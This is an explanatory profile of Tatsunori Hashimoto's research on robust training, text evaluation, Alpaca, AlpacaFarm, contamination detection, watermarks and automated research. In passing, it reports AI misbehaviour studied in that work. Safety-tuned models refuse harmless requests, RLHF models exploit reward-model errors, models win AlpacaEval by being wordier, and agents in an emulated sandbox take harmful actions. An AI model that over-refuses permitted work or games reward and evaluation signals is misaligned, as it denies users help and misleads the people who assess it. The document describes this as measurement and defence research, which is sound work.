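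Majority data can help when the groups differ in their inputs but follow the same rule for labels. If τ measures how much their inputs overlap, from 0 to 1, the limit becomes

$$\frac{1}{200\,\left(n_{\min}(2-\tau) + n_{\mathrm{maj}}\,\tau\right)^{1/3}}$$

With 1,000 minority and 100,000 majority examples, the sum in brackets is 2,000 when there is no overlap and 51,500 when the overlap is one half. An overlap of one half therefore lowers the limit to about a third of its value with no overlap. The authors think that real datasets rarely have this much overlap.

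They also trained image classifiers on 2,500 cats and 500 dogs. Adding dogs raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while adding cats helped little or lowered it. The same pattern held for group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). But the theory covers only the hardest cases and assumes little more than smoothness, so a method that uses additional structure in the data can still do better than discarding examples from the larger group.

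### When losses are not comparable

Group DRO also assumes that a higher loss means worse performance. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found that this assumption fails in speech recognition across languages. The standard loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the models recognised best. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the error rate of the worst language in seven of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14.

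Bartelds and colleagues, who include Hashimoto, made two changes. They compared languages on batches with roughly the same total length of audio, and they slowed the growth of weights that were already large:

$$q_g \propto q_g \exp\left(\frac{\eta\, L_g}{q_g + \alpha}\right)$$

Here *q* is a language's weight, *L* its loss, η the step size and α a smoothing setting. If two languages have constant losses of 2 and 1, ordinary group DRO eventually gives all the weight to the first. With α = 0.1, the new rule settles at weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

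The new method reduced the worst language's error rate in all 14 settings. In the best case, where the worst language was Cantonese, the share of wrong characters fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, a relative reduction of 47.1%. Even so, a transcript with half its characters wrong is of little use.

### What Duchi and Liang contributed

The bylines and references suggest that Duchi's main contribution was the mathematics of optimization. He did not co-write *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, but its worst-case formulation builds on his work with Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong, and its dual form comes from a paper he wrote with Namkoong. He worked directly with Hashimoto on *Derivative free optimization via repeated classification* (Hashimoto, Yadlowsky and Duchi, 2018), which presents a way to minimise a function that one can only measure in batches, as in laboratory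 experiments. A classifier learns which region gives low values, and the next batch of measurements concentrates there. They tested the method on problems including DNA binding and aircraft wing design.

Liang co-authored the 2018 fairness paper, the language-modelling paper and the group DRO paper, which applied these ideas to language tasks and neural networks. He also worked with Hashimoto on text generation.

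### Writing text and measuring its quality

*Generating Sentences by Editing Prototypes* (2017) describes a program that writes a sentence by picking an existing one at random and editing it, whereas most language models write from scratch, one word at a time. The idea came from observing that many sentences are small variations on others. In a collection of restaurant reviews, 70% of the test sentences shared at least half their words with some training sentence, by a standard measure of overlap. *A Retrieve-and-Edit Framework for Predicting Structured Outputs* (2018), by Hashimoto, Guu, Oren and Liang, extends this to tasks such as writing code from a description. The program finds a relevant example, then adapts it.

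Programs that reuse sentences are hard to evaluate. Human judges can tell whether a sentence is good but not which sentences a program would never write, so a program that merely copied its training data could get top marks. Perplexity reveals this lack of variety but measures quality poorly.

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) combined the two approaches in a score called HUSE. It is twice the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell human sentences from the model's. A score of 0 means the classifier is always right, and 1 means it does no better than guessing. They proved that the best possible classifier needs only each sentence's probability in human writing and its probability under the model.

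The model supplies the second number. For the first, the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged their ratings. On sentences from Reddit, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of each sentence's frequency. The researchers then plotted 100 human and 100 machine sentences by their two numbers and classified each one by its 16 nearest neighbours. Running the classifier on human ratings alone gives a separate score for quality, and the drop in score when the model's probabilities are added shows how much variety is missing. A low HUSE score proves that a program is flawed, but a high score does not prove that it is good, because a better classifier might still find differences.

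The scores showed a trade-off between quality and diversity that human ratings alone would not have shown. Developers can make a program's sentences more polished by lowering its temperature setting, which makes it favour probable words. For a program that wrote news headlines, this raised the quality score from 0.58 to 0.92 but cut the diversity score from 0.95 to 0.34, and the overall HUSE score fell from 0.53 to 0.26. A chat program showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss.

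The highest HUSE score was 0.86, for a language model that wrote single news sentences. Scores were lowest for finishing short stories, where a neural network scored 0.06. Reusing endings from existing stories raised quality from 0.15 to 0.47 but lowered diversity from 0.91 to 0.53, and HUSE fell to zero.

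## What has his Stanford group produced, and who has worked in it?

At Stanford, Hashimoto has worked mostly on language models that follow instructions and on ways to test them. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes his group's work as covering instruction-following models, benchmarks for safety and capabilities, and membership inference, which is determining whether a model saw a particular text in training. Since 2024 the group has also studied how to train models when data are scarce and whether models can do research themselves.

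### Students, postdocs and colleagues

Hashimoto has co-advised most of his doctoral students with another professor. Liang co-advised Yann Dubois, now a researcher at OpenAI, and Xiang Lisa Li, whose speaker page on Underline lists both advisers. Carlos Guestrin co-advised Xuechen Li, according to Facebook Research's 2023 fellowship page, *Xuechen Li*. On their own websites, Meister names Hashimoto and Guestrin as her advisers, Band names Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma, and Si names Hashimoto and Diyi Yang. Hashimoto and Christopher Potts supervise Tristan Thrush, who studies how to choose better training data, according to Stanford Data Science's *Tristan Thrush*.

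At least three postdocs have also worked with Hashimoto. Esin Durmus worked with him and Dan Jurafsky from 2020 to 2022 and is now a research scientist at Anthropic, according to *dan's lab*, the alumni list of Jurafsky's Stanford group. Chatterji worked with Hashimoto and Liang before joining the team behind Meta's Llama models. Santurkar worked with Hashimoto, Liang and Ma.

Other researchers who have published with him repeatedly include Tianyi Zhang, Ishaan Gulrajani, Christopher Mohri, Ian Covert and Rohan Taori, though co-authorship alone does not show that he advised them. Taori did his doctorate at Stanford and now works at Anthropic, according to Foundation Capital's *Building the next generation of AI models*.

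His most frequent faculty co-author is Liang. According to dblp, he has also published regularly with Guestrin, Jurafsky, Yang, the statistician Emmanuel Candès and James Zou, who works on machine learning and medicine.

Hashimoto and Liang also teach together. Stanford's *CS336* (2026) lists them as the instructors of Language Modeling from Scratch, which also ran in 2024 and 2025. Students build a language model themselves, from cleaning the data to training and evaluating the model. The course takes this approach from operating-systems classes in which students write a whole system. Band was on the teaching staff in 2025.

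### Alpaca

In early 2023, academics could use ChatGPT but could not study how OpenAI had trained it. Meta had just given researchers access to LLaMA, a family of models that predicted text well but followed instructions poorly. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made the smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, follow instructions by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses, a method called instruction tuning.

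Paying people to write tens of thousands of examples would have been expensive, so the team used another model to write them. They started with 175 instructions and responses that people had written for an earlier project, Self-Instruct. Using samples of these as prompts, they had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, generate 52,000 similar examples for less than $500. Training LLaMA on the new examples took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

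Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Foundation Capital describes the result as "ChatGPT-level performance", which goes too far because the comparison was with a different OpenAI model, the judges were members of the team, and most of the tasks called for short answers. Alpaca also made confident mistakes, such as saying that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma.

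The team put a demo of Alpaca online and took it down about a week later. Stanford told the news site The Register that the demo had largely served its purpose, hosting was costly, and the content filters were inadequate. The data and training code stayed public. The team restricted Alpaca to academic use because LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and the model was not safe enough for general release.

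Later work by the group helped explain why such cheap training could matter so much. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared ten models and found that instruction tuning, not size, determined how well they summarised news without being shown examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Federico Bianchi, Hashimoto and others found that including a few hundred safety examples in the instruction-tuning data, about 3% of the set, made LLaMA much less likely to comply with harmful requests. With too many, the model also refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

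### AlpacaFarm and simulated human feedback

Alpaca learned only from examples. Companies usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. People see two responses to the same instruction and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each response a score *r* that predicts these choices:

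$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores two points more, it predicts 88%. The language model is then trained to write responses with high scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the original model.

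Collecting enough human comparisons of model outputs is slow and expensive. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li, Taori, Hashimoto and others used language models in place of people during development, at about one forty-fifth of the cost. With this simulated feedback, researchers can try out training methods and pay for human feedback only once a method looks promising.

People disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a single consistent model imitates a group of them poorly. The researchers therefore used 13 simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models with different prompts, and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. This noise was important for reproducing a known problem with RLHF. As training raises the reward score, people at first like the responses more, but eventually the responses get worse because the model exploits errors in the reward model.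 The noisy annotators reproduced this decline, while a single GPT-4 annotator did not.

The researchers checked the simulator in two ways. First, on individual comparisons, the noise-free version used for evaluation agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, while one human annotator agreed with the majority of the others 66% of the time. Second, they trained models with several methods, once on simulated feedback and once on human feedback, and ranked the methods by how often the models' responses beat those of text-davinci-003. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

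PPO raised the win rate from 44% to 55% with human feedback and from 37% to 47% in the simulator. The simulator therefore estimated the improvement fairly accurately, but not the absolute win rates. This is good evidence for using it to choose between methods on similar tasks. It is weaker evidence for using it on tasks that require expert knowledge, because the instructions were mostly simple and the human feedback came from a small group of crowdworkers.

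Simulated judges, like human ones, also tend to favor long answers. The project's evaluation method became AlpacaEval, a public ranking of models, and developers could raise a model's rank by making it wordier. When Dubois, Balázs Galambosi, Liang and Hashimoto prompted one GPT-4 model to be brief or wordy, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 23% to 64%. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), they fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices that included the difference in length, then used it to calculate what the judge would have preferred had the lengths been equal. This narrowed the range to between 42% and 52% and raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

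### Has a model already seen the test?

A benchmark score means little if the questions and answers were in the model's training data. Outsiders usually cannot inspect those data, but Yonatan Oren, Meister, Chatterji, Faisal Ladhak and Hashimoto found a way to detect the problem from the model's probabilities alone. Their method, described in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models*, works because the order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary.

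A test with three questions can be arranged in six orders. If a model has never seen the test file, there is a one in six chance that it will assign the highest probability to the published order. A model that memorised the file will tend to assign the published order a higher probability than the others. The published order could easily rank first by luck when there are only three questions, but ten questions have more than 3.6 million possible orders, which makes luck a poor explanation.

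Nobody needs to try every order. If a researcher shuffles the questions 99 times and the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, the chance of this happening with a model that had not seen the file is one in 100. To detect weaker traces of memory, the authors divide a long test into blocks and calculate for each block

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(\text{shuffle } j)$$

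where *m* is the number of shuffles. Without contamination, the values of *s* average out to about zero. A standard statistical test then shows whether their average is too high to be chance.

The researchers tested the method by planting test sets in the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. It reliably detected sets that appeared ten times or more, but usually missed those that appeared only once. They also applied it to five public models, including LLaMA 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

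A positive result is strong evidence because its rate of false alarms is known. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since the method misses cases where a developer shuffled or reworded the questions before training. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not reveal, and it gives false alarms if the published order is not arbitrary, for example when questions run from easy to hard.

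### Whose opinions, and whose text?

Several projects from these years were about which people a model represents, a question related to Hashimoto's earlier work on minority groups. *Jury Learning*, his project with Gordon and Bernstein, trains a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a comment. A developer then chooses the make-up of a "jury", such as half women and half men, and the system predicts its verdict. When content moderators and other practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

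In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus, Hashimoto and others introduced OpinionQA, which they built from 1,498 questions in American opinion polls. They compared the answers of nine language models with those of 60 demographic groups. The typical gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and asking a model to answer as a member of a group did not close the gap. In a follow-up, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) found that models are more accurate when they describe a group's spread of opinions than when they simulate it by answering as its members.

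A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that shows which model wrote a passage. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Rohith Kuditipudi, John Thickstun, Hashimoto and Liang, describes a watermark that uses a secret sequence of random numbers to choose the model's words. Averaged over possible sequences, every word keeps its normal probability, but anyone who has the sequence can check whether a text matches it. For two models, the team could detect a watermarked passage of 35 tokens (words or pieces of words) even after random edits to 40% or more of it. Alpaca's watermarked text was harder to detect, because many instructions leave little room for random choice in the answer.

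### Reasoning and scarce data

By 2025, developers were improving models by letting them write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had shown with its o1 model that this worked, but had not published the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the effect. They selected 1,000 hard, varied and well-made questions from a pool of 59,000 and paired each with a chain of reasoning from a Google model. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on these examples in 26 minutes, using 16 graphics processors.

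They also found a simple way to control how long the model reasons. They shorten its reasoning by cutting it off and making the model answer. They lengthen it by stopping the model from finishing and adding the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

Longer reasoning raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers on a 30-question test. The stronger finding is that 1,000 examples were enough. As with Alpaca, though, the examples came from a more capable model, and Qwen's original training had already included a lot of mathematics.

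*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), by Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto, deals with that original training. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of web text, so the paper asks how best to use a fixed amount of text when computing power is no obstacle. The obvious approach, training larger models on the same text many times, eventually fails because the models memorise it. As with group DRO, stronger regularization helped. The best setting for weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, was about 30 times the usual one. With this setting, the loss kept falling as the number of parameters *N* grew, roughly as

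$$L(N) \approx E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where *A* and α are constants and *E* is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions gave a lower *E* than making one model larger. The best combination needed about a fifth as much text as the baseline to reach the same loss. A single model one-eighth the size of the combined group could learn to imitate it and keep 83% of the benefit. The main experiments used only 200 million tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions, so the forecast of similar gains at that scale depends on extending the fitted curves a long way.

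### Can language models do research?

Si, Yang and Hashimoto have tested this in three stages. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal on a topic in language processing, and a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. The team rewrote them all in a common style to hide their origin, and 79 experts then rated them on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI proposals averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8, though the AI proposals seemed slightly less feasible. Of the 4,000 ideas the program generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

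Because a proposal can look original and still fail, the same three authors tested ideas in practice in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They recruited 43 researchers, assigned each a human or AI idea at random and had them carry it out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their initial lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. This study is a better test than the first, although 43 projects are too few to settle small differences.

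Carrying out ideas by hand is too slow to give a model much feedback. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which Si and Hashimoto wrote with Zitong Yang, Yejin Choi, Candès and Diyi Yang, automates this step too. A language model proposes changes to a training program, another system writes the code and runs the experiment, and the results guide the next round of proposals. In one of two tests, this method cut the time needed to train a small language model to a target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. In the other, it raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%.

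Both gains came within ten rounds of search, after which progress often stalled. The researchers also used the results as rewards to train the model that proposed ideas. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not, because it converged on a few simple changes that were sure to run. Both research problems have a clear numerical goal and experiments that finish quickly, which makes them easier to automate than research in which someone must first decide what to measure.

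### Public statements on risk, safety and regulation

Hashimoto takes his clearest public position on regulation in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), which he wrote with Peter Henderson, then a Stanford doctoral student, and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley. They ask whether American law would hold a company responsible if its model falsely accused someone of a crime, helped a user commit one or contributed to a death.

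One obstacle to such a claim is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The three authors argue that whether the law protects an AI system depends on how the system works. A program that quotes a web page is closer to the websites the law protects than one that composes a new accusation. Even without that protection, a claim could fail. Defamation, for instance, often depends on what the speaker knew, a test that is hard to apply to a program. They conclude that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, and that courts should consider what design choices their rulings will encourage. For example, a rule that rewarded companies for knowing less about their models' faults would discourage testing.

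He has taken a similar position on copyright. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), with Henderson, Liang, Lemley and others, warns that the American fair-use exception may not cover every model trained on copyrighted work, especially one whose output resembles the originals and competes with them. It recommends developing technical safeguards alongside the law.

The Alpaca team also explained why it published. It acknowledged that a cheap recipe could help people who wanted to cause harm, but argued that it would also let academics study the faults of such models and work on defences. It judged that the benefits of this release outweighed the risks. These are joint statements, so they don't show what Hashimoto would have written alone.

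Hashimoto's research suggests some of the risks he considers worth studying. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024) tests AI agents, which can take actions such as sending e-mails or moving money. One language model simulates the agents' tools, so that mistakes do no real damage, and another looks for harmful actions. Even the safest agent of the time failed in 23.9% of the test cases. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), which he wrote with Yangjun Ruan and Chris Maddison, used about 100 public models to show that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models can be predicted from smaller ones. His grant from Schmidt Sciences has a similar aim, to spot unsafe capabilities early.

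Hashimoto does not say in either paper how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He appears to have made no public statement about catastrophic or existential risk from AI, or about whether governments should pause or restrict its development.
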